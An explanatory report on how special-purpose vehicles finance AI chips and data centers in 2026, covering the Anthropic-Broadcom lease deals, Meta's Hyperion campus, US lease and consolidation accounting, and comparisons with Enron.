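# Off-balance-sheet vehicles in 2026 AI chip and data-center financing

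## How a vehicle borrows money, buys chips and leases them out

A special-purpose vehicle is a company that exists for one transaction. In AI financing, the vehicle borrows money, uses it to buy chips or build a data center, and leases them to an AI developer or a large technology company. The vehicle owns the assets and owes the debt, and the tenant pays it rent. These arrangements are called "off balance sheet" because the tenant often does not have to record the vehicle's debt as its own. Technology companies moved more than $120 billion of data-center spending off their balance sheets in roughly eighteen months, according to *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom*, a March 2026 client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

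Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, is the borrower in one chip-leasing deal disclosed in October 2026, while a separate vehicle is the borrower in another. In the first, the chip designer Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of chip capacity. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story of October 1, draws these figures from Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing. Three banks and the investment manager Blackstone announced the second deal, a $63 billion financing, on October 26. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a newly formed vehicle that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic.

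### From the lease to the last repayment

A tenant first commits to rent a set quantity of equipment for a fixed term, often before the equipment exists, and lenders then advance money against the promised rent. The research organization Epoch AI traced an earlier Anthropic vehicle of about $35 billion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and found that the financing began with Anthropic's commitment to a five-year lease.

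Because the rent has to repay the debt, lenders read the lease closely and sometimes help write it. *GPU infrastructure*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists the clauses that matter, including any that let the tenant terminate at will, require it to pay for a minimum amount whether or not it uses the equipment ("take-or-pay"), or give it credits against its payments when service is poor. Simon Connor of the firm describes banks reviewing and amending the contracts while the other parties are still negotiating them.

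A sponsor, usually an investment firm, forms the vehicle and puts in equity, which is its own money and takes the first loss. The equity can be very small compared with the debt. In the $35 billion Anthropic vehicle, it was about $800 million, or a little over 2 percent, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors.

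Lenders supply the rest in tranches, slices of debt with different ranks and interest rates. Senior lenders hold a first lien. A lien is a legal right to take and sell a borrower's property, called collateral, if the borrower does not pay. Junior lenders hold a second lien, so they are repaid from the sale only after the senior lenders have recovered everything, and they charge more interest as a result. In the $63 billion deal, the senior debt comes to about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent, two people familiar with the terms told Reuters, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging that part. Only Blackstone has committed money to the second-lien part. This is private credit, which means lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets.

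The vehicle then pays the chipmaker. Lenders can release the money gradually. Epoch AI reports that lenders to the $35 billion vehicle release it in about 16 stages as racks of chips arrive, so that the vehicle never borrows much against undelivered equipment.

The vehicle uses the tenant's rent to pay interest and repay principal. Chip loans currently run for three to five years because lenders assume that chips lose value quickly, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*. When CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, borrowed against its chips, lenders liked both the high single-digit interest rate and the schedule of regular payments that repaid the whole principal. Their biggest concern was how much the chips would be worth later, according to 9fin, a credit-market news service.

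Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle buys $10 billion of chips with $0.2 billion of equity, $7 billion of senior debt at 6 percent and $2.8 billion of junior debt at 9 percent, and repays each loan in five equal annual payments. The yearly payment on a loan of size L, at interest rate r over n years, is L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). The vehicle therefore owes the senior lenders about $1.66 billion a year and the junior lenders about $0.72 billion, so the rent has to reach $2.38 billion a year before the sponsor earns anything.

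Suppose the tenant stops paying after the second year. The vehicle still owes $4.44 billion of senior debt and $1.82 billion of junior debt. If the used chips sell for $5 billion, the senior lenders recover everything, the junior lenders get the remaining $0.56 billion and lose 69 percent of their claim, and the sponsor loses all its equity. If the chips sell for $4 billion, the junior lenders get nothing and the senior lenders lose $0.44 billion.

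Chipmakers have begun to cover that last kind of shortfall with residual value guarantees, which are promises to pay lenders or owners if an asset ends up worth less than an agreed amount. Broadcom gives the $63 billion vehicle what it calls "residual value support", for an amount equal to the first-lien debt. Nvidia has promised the financiers of a $500 billion leasing program that its leased chips will keep at least 25 percent of their original value during the lease. Pinsent Masons warns tenants not to expect to rely on this promise, since Nvidia made it to the financiers.

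### What each party wants

The tenant wants equipment now and payments spread over years. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, by Epoch AI's figures, so it could hardly have bought $35 billion of chips with its own cash. Hyperscalers, the few very large cloud and data-center companies such as Meta and Microsoft, can borrow cheaply in their own names and lease for a different reason. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) explains that these structures let them build without raising the debt ratios on which their credit ratings depend. In both cases, the tenant's rent must cover the lenders' interest and the sponsor's profit. Pinsent Masons points out that leasing doesn't increase the factories' capacity, so a tenant with financing may still have to wait for chips.

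Selling to a vehicle can bring a chipmaker sales that might otherwise come later or not at all. The vehicle pays for the hardware on the chipmaker's terms, and the chipmaker doesn't have to collect rent over time. In June 2026 Broadcom and two investment managers, Apollo and Blackstone, set up a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo (2026) described the $35 billion Anthropic deal as the platform's first transaction. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using its own financial strength to support chip sales on a huge scale and that Broadcom was having to follow. If a chipmaker guarantees the vehicle's debt, it may in effect have to give back part of the sale price.

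Lenders want steady interest and several ways to recover their money, but they do not all agree on which of those ways they are relying on. Clifford Chance reports that many ask whether they are lending against the hardware, the customer's contract, or the wider set of suppliers and supporters around the deal. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026), a law firm, puts almost the same question at the top of its list for investors. The answer matters because a fund that relies on the rent needs to study the tenant's business, while one that relies on a guarantee needs to study the chipmaker's.

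The sponsor invests a small stake and earns whatever the vehicle has left after paying its lenders. It may also want to own some of the debt. According to capefearadvisors, Apollo sponsors the $35 billion vehicle, holds the equity that takes the first loss, and also buys senior notes. Apollo owns an insurer, Athene, which needs long-term investments to match the retirement products it sells, so a large supply of new debt is probably worth as much to Apollo as the equity return. Neither the June nor the October announcement includes the sponsor's expected return.

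### Four arrangements that news reports run together

The vehicle in the steps above leases new equipment to the tenant. It buys the chips from the maker, and the tenant never owns them. Reporters and lawyers often write that such vehicles lease assets "back" to the tenant. Quinn Emanuel uses the phrase for data-center vehicles in general, including those that build or buy the facility themselves. The word "back" suggests that the tenant once owned the assets, which it did not in the Broadcom deals.

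In **a sale and leaseback**, the tenant starts as the owner. It sells the asset for cash and pays rent to keep using it, according to American Bankruptcy Institute materials for lawyers. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* treats it as a way for data-center operators and hyperscalers to raise money from property they already have. This differs from a lease of new equipment, which spares the tenant from buying the equipment in the first place. Some deals called leasebacks don't fit this description well. Tom's Hardware reported a $1.5 billion "leaseback" in which Lambda, a cloud company, rents its own servers to Nvidia. Nvidia had sold Lambda the chips as ordinary merchandise.

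With **a direct loan**, the company that uses the equipment is also the borrower. Broadcom's $42 billion commitment is in this category, although its purpose is to pay for a lease. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two separate agreements attached to the prospectus. One requires an Anthropic subsidiary to pay Broadcom quarterly fees for equipment. The other lets Anthropic cover those fees by issuing notes to Broadcom, which never pays out any cash. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. Each time Anthropic issues notes, the fees they cover become Anthropic's own debt. By contrast, the $63 billion vehicle is itself the borrower, and Anthropic is only the source of its rent.

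Other **vehicles own buildings**. In the best-known case, a vehicle raised more than $27 billion of debt in 2025 for Meta's Louisiana data center. Anthropic depends on both kinds of vehicle. Epoch AI counted five project companies that had borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, which supplies computing capacity, will rent these data centers and provide the space to Anthropic. The $35 billion vehicle owns the chips Anthropic uses.

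Financing a building differs from financing chips in both timing and collateral. A building lender pays before construction and waits for rent until the developer delivers; if the developer is late, the lease may never take effect. The first lease at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, runs for ten years, at least twice as long as a typical chip lease, with options for ten more. Cleary Gottlieb estimates that a data center lasts for decades and an AI chip for about seven years, or perhaps as little as three. The firm also estimates that an AI data center costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the shell and $21 million to $31 million with the chips and servers included, so the equipment that ages fastest accounts for more than half the cost. A building is also difficult collateral. Quinn Emanuel notes that AI data centers have cooling, power systems and layouts designed for one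 kind of machine, and that converting them to ordinary cloud computing is expensive.

### Why lenders want a separate company

A lender to a vehicle only has to assess one lease, one set of equipment and the vehicle's own debt. Lending directly to Anthropic or Meta would mean judging the whole business and competing with its other creditors. Epoch AI adds that the arrangement suits Broadcom, the guarantor, because it can specify what event triggers its support and cap how much it pays.

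The larger benefit appears if the tenant goes bankrupt. A well-made vehicle is what lawyers call "bankruptcy remote", meaning that its assets and debts are separate from those of the companies around it. The tenant's other creditors cannot sell the chips, because the vehicle owns them. Owning the chips does not let the vehicle take them back at once, however, because US bankruptcy law halts most attempts to collect from a bankrupt company or repossess what it is using. The company can keep each lease if it pays the missed rent and continues paying, or it can reject the lease, return the equipment and leave the vehicle with an unsecured claim for the lost rent. An AI developer that means to stay in business needs computing capacity, so it has a strong reason to keep at least some of its leases. The weeks before it decides are awkward for the owner, and the law firm Chapman and Cutler (2018)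 included a separate section on the rent due in that period in its guide to equipment leases.

All of this assumes that a court accepts the documents as written. In a sale and leaseback, the tenant's transfer of the asset has to be a "true sale". If a court decides it was really a loan secured by the asset, Quinn Emanuel explains, the asset may go back into the tenant's bankruptcy estate, and the lenders lose the protection they were counting on. A vehicle that bought its chips from Broadcom does not face that challenge, because the tenant never owned the chips, but it can face a related one over the lease. In *PCH Associates*, a 1986 case that the American Bankruptcy Institute uses as its starting point, a federal appeals court looked at the economic substance of a property deal to decide whether it was a "true lease". Courts examine equipment leases in a similar way, and an agreement that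 gives the tenant the equipment for its entire useful life, or lets the tenant buy it at the end for a token sum, looks much more like a loan. If a court treated the chip lease as a loan, the vehicle would be a secured lender to the tenant, and the tenant might keep the chips while the court rescheduled or reduced its payments.

Separation has a drawback for the lenders too. Unless someone has given a guarantee, they can claim only against the vehicle, which has no other business to draw on. If the tenant rejects the lease, the vehicle is left with used chips and has to find another tenant or a buyer.

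## What "off the balance sheet" means in the accounts

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular date. The notes to it include promises that the company has made but does not yet have to list as liabilities. A tenant usually discloses its obligations under an AI lease in the notes first, then records them on the balance sheet when the equipment arrives. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, covers vehicles in its rules on consolidation (Topic 810), leases (Topic 842) and guarantees (Topic 460). Each company applies the rules to its own position, so the tenant, the chipmaker and the sponsor can report very different amounts for the same vehicle.

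### Who has to consolidate the vehicle

A company that consolidates a vehicle adds all the vehicle's assets and debts to its own accounts, as if the two were one business. Normally, whoever holds most of the votes in a company consolidates it. That rule works poorly for financing vehicles, because their contracts settle almost everything in advance and leave shareholders little to vote on. FASB therefore has a separate test for what it calls variable interest entities.

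A vehicle belongs in this category if, for example, its equity is too small for it to operate without further support. Accountants presume that equity below 10 percent of total assets is too small, although a company can try to show otherwise. Equity in the $35 billion Anthropic vehicle is a little over 2 percent.

A company must consolidate such an entity if it both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic results and has to bear losses, or can collect gains, that could be significant to the entity. A junior lender may stand to lose billions and still not consolidate, because it doesn't direct those activities. A manager that makes all the decisions for an ordinary market fee usually doesn't consolidate either, because it has little of its own money at stake.

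The difficult step with a chip vehicle is deciding which of its activities matter most. While the rent arrives on time, there is little to direct. The vehicle's results depend more on who can re-lease or sell the used chips, and on who takes charge after a missed payment. A sponsor that holds those rights and also takes the first loss is a likely candidate to consolidate the vehicle. A chipmaker that guarantees the senior debt is clearly exposed to significant losses, so its accountants have to focus on whether it has power over those activities. If the contract lets the chipmaker take over the equipment and choose the next tenant, the case for consolidation is stronger.

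An ordinary tenant is less likely to have to consolidate the vehicle, because accountants generally treat fixed rent as income for the vehicle and not as a share in its gains and losses. That changes if the tenant has guaranteed the equipment's residual value or can buy the equipment at a fixed price, since the tenant can then lose or gain as the equipment's value changes.

Sometimes no company consolidates a vehicle because unrelated parties share power over it and must agree on every important decision. A company that has a stake in the vehicle but does not consolidate it must still disclose the most it could lose. It must also keep reassessing whether it should consolidate, because a default or a change in the contracts can shift power between the parties. This judgment can greatly change the debt a company reports. Meta's Louisiana vehicle borrowed $27.3 billion, while Meta recorded only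 an investment of $2.37 billion, according to Huxiu's *“消失”的万亿债务* ("Trillions in 'Vanished' Debt", 2026).

### When a lease becomes the tenant's liability

Large US companies used to report most operating leases only in the notes to their accounts. Since 2019, Topic 842 has required them to put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet. On the commencement date, when the owner makes the equipment available for use, the tenant records a liability and an asset, which is the right to use the equipment.

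The liability is the present value of the remaining rent, meaning the future payments reduced to reflect the interest the tenant would pay on a comparable loan. For equal annual payments of P over n years at interest rate r, it is P × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r. The invented vehicle from the previous section borrowed $9.8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips. If its tenant pays $2.4 billion a year for five years and the interest rate is 8 percent, the tenant's opening liability is $9.6 billion, almost as much as the vehicle owes its lenders. After the first year's rent, the liability falls to $7.9 billion.

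Before the commencement date, the tenant in this example records no lease liability. It has signed a binding contract, but the owner has not yet delivered anything for it to use. Accountants do not record a liability for a promise that both sides still have to perform, though the tenant has to describe significant leases of this kind in its notes. When equipment arrives in batches, as it does in the $35 billion vehicle, the liability can grow with each batch. However, a tenant that already controls a building under construction, for instance because it can buy the building at any point, records the project as its own before the lease begins.

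Topic 842 divides leases into finance leases and operating leases. A finance lease resembles buying the asset on credit, and analysts usually count the liability as debt. FASB regards the liability under an operating lease as an operating obligation, and companies must show it separately. An operating lease is therefore on the balance sheet but may be missing from the company's reported debt.

A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five conditions, two of which are especially relevant to chips. The first is that the lease covers most of the equipment's remaining life, for which many accountants use 75 percent as a guide. The second is that the present value of the rent, plus any residual value the tenant guarantees, is nearly all of the equipment's value, commonly 90 percent. The invented lease reaches 96 percent on the second condition, so it is a finance lease. At an interest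 rate of 11 percent it would reach only 89 percent and might pass as an operating lease if it met none of the other conditions. A tenant that repays nearly the whole cost of its chips within five years will often struggle to avoid a finance lease.

A tenant can keep more of a building's cost off its balance sheet, because the lease can be much shorter than the building's life. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion a year to rent. Discounted at 6 percent, the lease liability is $11.5 billion for a 20-year lease and $3.5 billion for a four-year lease. Options to renew the four-year lease add to the liability only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to use them. The owner's lenders will want protection in case the tenant leaves after four years, and a residual value guarantee from the tenant can provide it.

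The tenant's liability includes only the part of that guarantee that it will probably have to pay, even if the maximum is far higher. Suppose the chip tenant guarantees that its equipment will be worth at least $1 billion after five years and expects to owe $0.2 billion. It adds about $0.14 billion to its liability, the present value of the expected payment. But it must count the whole guarantee when deciding whether the lease is a finance lease. A guarantee from Broadcom or another unrelated company adds nothing to the tenant's liability, because the tenant did not give it.

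Charges that depend on how much the tenant uses the equipment also stay off the balance sheet, and the tenant records them as expenses when they arise. Many cloud contracts stay off it entirely, because a contract contains a lease only if the customer controls the use of a specific asset. If the cloud provider decides which machines do the work and can freely swap them, the customer is buying a service. Even if the customer has promised to pay for 10 years, it records a liability only for service it has received but not yet paid for.

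In a true sale and leaseback, if the leaseback would be a finance lease, accountants do not treat the deal as a sale. The tenant keeps the asset in its accounts and records the cash as a loan. An AI lab that sold chips it already owned to a vehicle and leased them back under the five-year lease above would therefore have debt on its balance sheet from the first day.

### What a guarantor records

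Under Topic 460, a guarantor records the fair value of its guarantee as a liability at the outset, even if it does not expect to pay. Fair value is roughly what an independent company would charge for the same guarantee, and it can be much smaller than the debt. If a chipmaker guarantees $7 billion of a vehicle's senior debt and the going price for that guarantee is $150 million, it records a liability of $150 million, and the other $6.85 billion does not appear on its balance sheet.

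The notes to the accounts must disclose more than the balance sheet does. A guarantor must explain what would trigger payment and what it could recover afterward, and it must give the maximum it might have to pay, however remote the possibility. It may have to record a further liability if its outlook for the guarantee worsens. A company that guarantees against a borrower's default generally estimates losses from the start, while other guarantors can wait until a payment becomes probable. Some guarantees count as derivatives, which a company has to revalue every quarter.

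When a chipmaker that provides a guarantee also sells to the vehicle, part of the sale price is in effect payment for the guarantee. The chipmaker therefore normally subtracts the guarantee's fair value from the price and records the rest as revenue. The estimate of that value affects reported sales as well as debt, and if it is too low, the chipmaker reports too much revenue.

Broadcom guarantees about $29 billion of the $35 billion vehicle's debt, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, who pieced the arrangement together from the filings of four companies other than Anthropic. AI labs can also be guarantors. Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-center provider's contract to buy electricity, according to the prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

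### Does a chip vehicle keep debt off Anthropic's books?

In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, an adjunct assistant professor there, describes the $35 billion vehicle as keeping its debt off Anthropic's books. This is true of the notes the vehicle sold to investors, which Anthropic did not issue and does not record unless it has to consolidate the vehicle. But the vehicle repays its lenders with Anthropic's fixed rent, and Anthropic normally has to record a liability for that rent as the chips become available. For a five-year chip lease, the structure mostly delays the liability and labels it as a lease instead of debt.

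Global Data Center Hub found that Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun by June 30, 2026, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. By comparison, Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026. The leases start between 2026 and 2028. The $63 billion vehicle helps to finance Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, which expects deliveries to start in 2027. Most of the effect on Anthropic's balance sheet is therefore still to come, and a low debt figure today is a poor guide to what the company will owe in two years.

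Anthropic's cloud contracts may never move onto its balance sheet. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which Anthropic owes regardless of how much computing it uses. To the extent that these contracts are for services, Anthropic will record them as expenses year by year. The same is true of much short-term capacity, since a tenant can choose to leave leases of a year or less off its balance sheet. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that this cost considerably more than comparable multi-year capacity.

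Broadcom's $42 billion loan commitment also works differently, because any lease fee that Anthropic covers with a note becomes Anthropic's own debt. Rijo found in the exhibits to the prospectus that the interest, normally 9 percent, is added to the balance each quarter. The balance therefore keeps growing until Anthropic repays it or the notes become shares, whereas paying rent in cash reduces what Anthropic owes.

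Lease obligations, like loans, can also come due early. Anthropic warned in the prospectus, KSL reported, that certain defaults could make a substantial part of its lease obligations payable immediately and restrict its use of the Broadcom notes at the same time. The balance sheet gives the value of rent spread over several years but does not show how much Anthropic might have to pay at once.

### Enron and the rules that followed

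Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, made off-balance-sheet vehicles notorious. At the time, a company could usually leave a special-purpose vehicle out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the vehicle and had put in equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets. Enron treated one vehicle, Chewco, as independent although an Enron employee ran it and much of its supposed outside equity was borrowed money backed by cash collateral. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts to include Chewco and a related partnership, which added more than $500 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000.

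Other Enron vehicles, known as the Raptors, promised to cover losses on Enron's investments. Their main asset was Enron stock. As the stock fell in 2001, the vehicles became unable to pay just when Enron needed them. This is wrong-way risk, the risk that a guarantor is least able to pay when its guarantee is called. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran the partnerships that invested in these vehicles and profited from their dealings with Enron.

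FASB required companies to record the fair value of guarantees in 2002 and introduced the variable interest entity in 2003. In 2009, after banks had used vehicles to hold mortgage securities, it adopted the current test, which is based on power over a vehicle and exposure to significant gains or losses from it. Congress ordered more disclosure of off-balance-sheet arrangements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study them. In 2005, the commission's staff estimated that US public companies had about $1.25 trillion of operating-lease payments outside their balance sheets, and recommended a new lease standard, which FASB finished in 2016. Since 2021, the SEC has no longer required companies to list their contractual obligations in a single table, which makes commitments harder to compare.

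Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, says that technology companies are using the trick that toppled Enron. The legal form and thin equity are similar to those of Enron's vehicles, and the $35 billion vehicle would have failed the old 3 percent equity test. Broadcom's guarantees also have a weakness similar to that of Enron's Raptors, because a collapse in demand for AI chips could hurt Broadcom's business and trigger the guarantees at the same time.

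Enron lied about who controlled its vehicles and who had paid for them. Broadcom and the banks announced the $63 billion vehicle in a press release that named the tenant, the lenders and the guarantor. Stanciuc quotes the analyst Gil Luria: "Enron's crime wasn't having special purpose vehicles. Enron's crime was hiding them." The AI vehicles own equipment that a tenant has agreed to rent, and current rules put that tenant's rent on its balance sheet once the lease begins. Even so, an investor who wants to understand the $35 billion vehicle must collect its terms from several companies' filings.

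### Why the totals range from $662 billion to $2.7 trillion

Several estimates of the technology industry's hidden obligations circulated in 2026. They measure different things.

| Origin of the estimate | Amount | Companies | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, a credit rating agency | $662 billion | Hyperscalers | Signed leases that have not begun |
| S&P, a credit rating agency, cited by Chicago Booth | About $675 billion | Hyperscalers | Signed leases that have not begun |
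| Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, cited by Stanciuc | $1.65 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | What Nikkei classes as hidden debt |
| Huxiu | $2.13 trillion | The same five | $831 billion of leases that have not begun, plus purchase and construction commitments |
| 9fin | $2.7 trillion | Hyperscalers, Nvidia and SpaceX | Leases that have not begun, plus binding purchase and supply commitments |

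The Moody's and S&P figures are close because they cover nearly the same contracts, so adding them would count the leases twice. The broader totals also include such leases. The lease figures differ partly because they are from different dates, and companies were signing leases quickly. Microsoft's commitments alone rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to 9fin.

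Nikkei's $1.65 trillion is the easiest figure to misread. Off-balance-sheet vehicles have borrowed far less than that, although Stanciuc writes that the full amount is tied up in them. Hepp's estimates for Chicago Booth put project and data-center loans at about $250 billion, private credit at $200 billion, asset-backed securities at $60 billion and loans against chips and similar assets at $35 billion. These total $545 billion, and not all of that money went to vehicles that serve the five companies. The rest of Nikkei's total must consist largely of commitments that nobody has yet financed with debt. Quinn Emanuel's figure of more than $120 billion over about 18 months is a better guide to how much spending technology companies have moved into vehicles.

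Purchase commitments make the largest totals especially hard to interpret. When Nvidia commits to buy components, it expects to turn them into chips and sell them fairly soon. This is a real obligation that could be costly if demand fell, but Nvidia has not borrowed money. A sector-wide total can also count the same equipment twice, once when Nvidia commits to buy the parts and again when a cloud company commits to buy the finished product.

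Even a total that covers only leases is not directly comparable with debt. Companies usually report the full rent they will pay on leases that have not begun, without discounting it to present value. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $15 billion to such a total, but discounted at 6 percent, it would create a liability of about $9.7 billion when it began. Stanciuc compares Nikkei's $1.65 trillion with $1.35 trillion of reported debt, and 9fin calculates that off-balance-sheet commitments make up 77 percent of its group's obligations. To the extent that these comparisons set future rent, which includes interest and the owner's profit, against loan principal, they overstate the off-balance-sheet share.

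Termination rights can matter even more. Cape Fear Advisors cites a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029. The payments from December 2026 onward total $37.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

Estimates for Anthropic alone show the same confusion. Kahn adds chip leases to cloud purchases and gets as much as $750 billion. Rijo reported that an amended prospectus a week later gave about $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30. Global Data Center Hub warns that several measures in the original filing overlap and cannot simply be added. It also notes that Anthropic's table of commitments omits an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing for 2028 to 2031. The $895.4 billion is the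 most complete published figure for what Anthropic has promised to pay, but it does not measure the company's debt or the amount that vehicles have borrowed on its behalf.

### "Shadow borrowing" and the rating agencies

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) defines "shadow borrowing" as obligations that are economically similar to debt but lie largely outside corporate balance sheets. The paper appeared in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, but it presents its authors' own views rather than the bank's. In its typical case, a hyperscaler owns a minority stake in a data-center vehicle, signs a long lease and perhaps gives a guarantee, while private credit funds and other investors hold the vehicle's debt.

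The term "off the balance sheet" fits a signed lease that has not begun, or a short lease with a large guarantee behind it, because the tenant has taken on much more risk than its balance sheet shows. It fits a five-year chip lease less well after delivery, when most of the obligation is on the balance sheet. Cancellable cloud contracts and component orders are even less like borrowing. Huxiu applies the term to the whole $1.65 trillion, which includes much more than the structure the BIS paper describes.

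The credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P calculate a company's debt themselves, and both generally add operating-lease liabilities to its reported borrowing. A hyperscaler therefore gains little with them by having an operating lease instead of a finance lease. The agencies can also add a guarantee to the guarantor's debt if they think the guarantor may have to pay. Leases that have not begun are harder to treat because the tenant does not yet have the equipment or any revenue from it. An agency can exclude these leases from current debt but include the future rent in its forecasts, so they can affect the rating before they appear on the balance sheet.

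This weakens one of the motives for using a vehicle. Cleary Gottlieb explained the structures partly as a way to protect the debt ratios behind a company's credit rating, but that works only for obligations that the rating agencies overlook or discount. Moody's and S&P have not overlooked the leases, since they produced two of the totals above. A company can still gain time before the liability counts in full, and a smaller liability if it can leave the lease early.

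A low rating makes that gain more valuable. In July 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB−, one step above junk, after the company's annual capital spending had risen from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion, according to Huxiu. Many insurers and pension funds restrict how much junk-rated debt they can own, so Oracle could lose some of its largest lenders if it is downgraded again. Microsoft is in a much stronger position. Huxiu found that it had issued no public bonds since 2024 and that its total debt had fallen, even as its commitments under leases that had not begun more than tripled.

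## Meta's Louisiana data-center vehicle

Hyperion is a data-center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Its financing combines a short lease with a large guarantee from Meta, the tenant. This arrangement keeps most of a building's cost off the tenant's balance sheet. Meta (2025) announced the deal on October 21, 2025. Funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, hold 80 percent of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta holds 20 percent. Meta oversees construction, will manage the property, and has agreed to rent all of it.

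### Who borrowed the money

Beignet Investor, a holding company that owns Blue Owl's 80 percent of the joint venture, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The venture itself did not issue the bonds. Once the campus opens, Meta will pay rent to the venture, which will pay Beignet its share, and Beignet will pay the bondholders.

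InforCapital's *PIMCO pockets $2bn from Meta's $27bn Hyperion debt* reports about $2.5 billion of equity alongside the bonds. Equity is therefore about 8 percent of the nearly $30 billion total, a larger share than in the $35 billion Anthropic vehicle. Meta announced a cash contribution of about $7 billion from Blue Owl's funds. If the equity was only $2.5 billion, at least $4.5 billion of that cash came from the bonds. Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised Morgan Stanley on the bond sale, describes the sale as a way to raise capital for the venture.

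The debt is larger than Blue Owl's share of the development costs. The two owners promised to fund about $27 billion of development in proportion to their stakes, so Blue Owl's share is about $21.6 billion. Much of the difference probably goes to interest, because the bonds cost about $1.8 billion a year and Meta's rent doesn't start until 2029.

At the start, Meta gave the venture land and unfinished buildings and received a cash payment of about $3 billion, according to the announcement. Meta's 2025 cash-flow statement, as reproduced by edgar.tools, shows $2.55 billion. If Blue Owl's $7 billion bought exactly 80 percent of the venture, Meta's remaining 20 percent was worth $1.75 billion, and adding the $2.55 billion payment values the land and buildings at roughly $4.3 billion.

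Only a small group of investors bought the bonds. PIMCO, a large bond manager, initially held about $18 billion of them, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta's data center debt* (2025). BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025). The bonds pay 6.581 percent and mature on May 30, 2049, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned summary of the deal. S&P, the only agency to rate the bonds, gave them an A+.

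### What the money pays for

Meta's announcement describes the $27 billion as the cost of buildings and "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure". The bonds do not pay for AI chips, and Meta has to provide the servers separately. At the end of March 2026, the servers and network equipment Meta owned across its whole business had cost $106 billion, according to its quarterly report.

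Hyperion's $27 billion price is consistent with a campus without chips. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) gives the capacity as 2.064 gigawatts, which puts the price at about $13 million per megawatt. That is within Cleary Gottlieb's range for a shell alone. By the firm's estimates, chips and servers would cost another $27 billion to $35 billion.

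Hyperion is often listed with the Anthropic chip vehicles, whose lenders have to estimate what five-year-old chips will sell for. Hyperion's lenders instead have to consider who else would want an enormous campus in rural Louisiana. A fall in demand for AI computing would reduce the value of both the campus and the chips.

Meta has since expanded its plans for the site. In July 2026 it put the infrastructure budget at $50 billion and the capacity at 5 gigawatts, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*. The venture's $27 billion does not cover a campus of that size.

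### A four-year lease and a 16-year guarantee

Meta's leases begin in 2029, each with an initial term of four years. Meta can renew each lease for a total of up to 20 years. The initial terms commit Meta to about $12.31 billion of rent, or roughly $3.1 billion a year.

Such short leases could not have supported the bonds on their own. If Beignet repaid its debt in equal annual payments from 2029 to 2049, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year and would still owe $24 billion when the initial leases ended.

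Meta covers this gap with a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must compensate the venture for any amount by which the property's market value falls below an agreed threshold. The thresholds total about $28 billion across all properties and decline over time.

Suppose the combined threshold has fallen to $25 billion by 2033, an invented figure, and Meta leaves the whole campus. If the campus is then worth $10 billion, Meta owes up to $15 billion. If it is worth $30 billion, Meta owes nothing. With a full payment, the venture has property and cash worth the larger of the campus's market value and the threshold. In this example, that is at least $25 billion, as long as Meta can pay.

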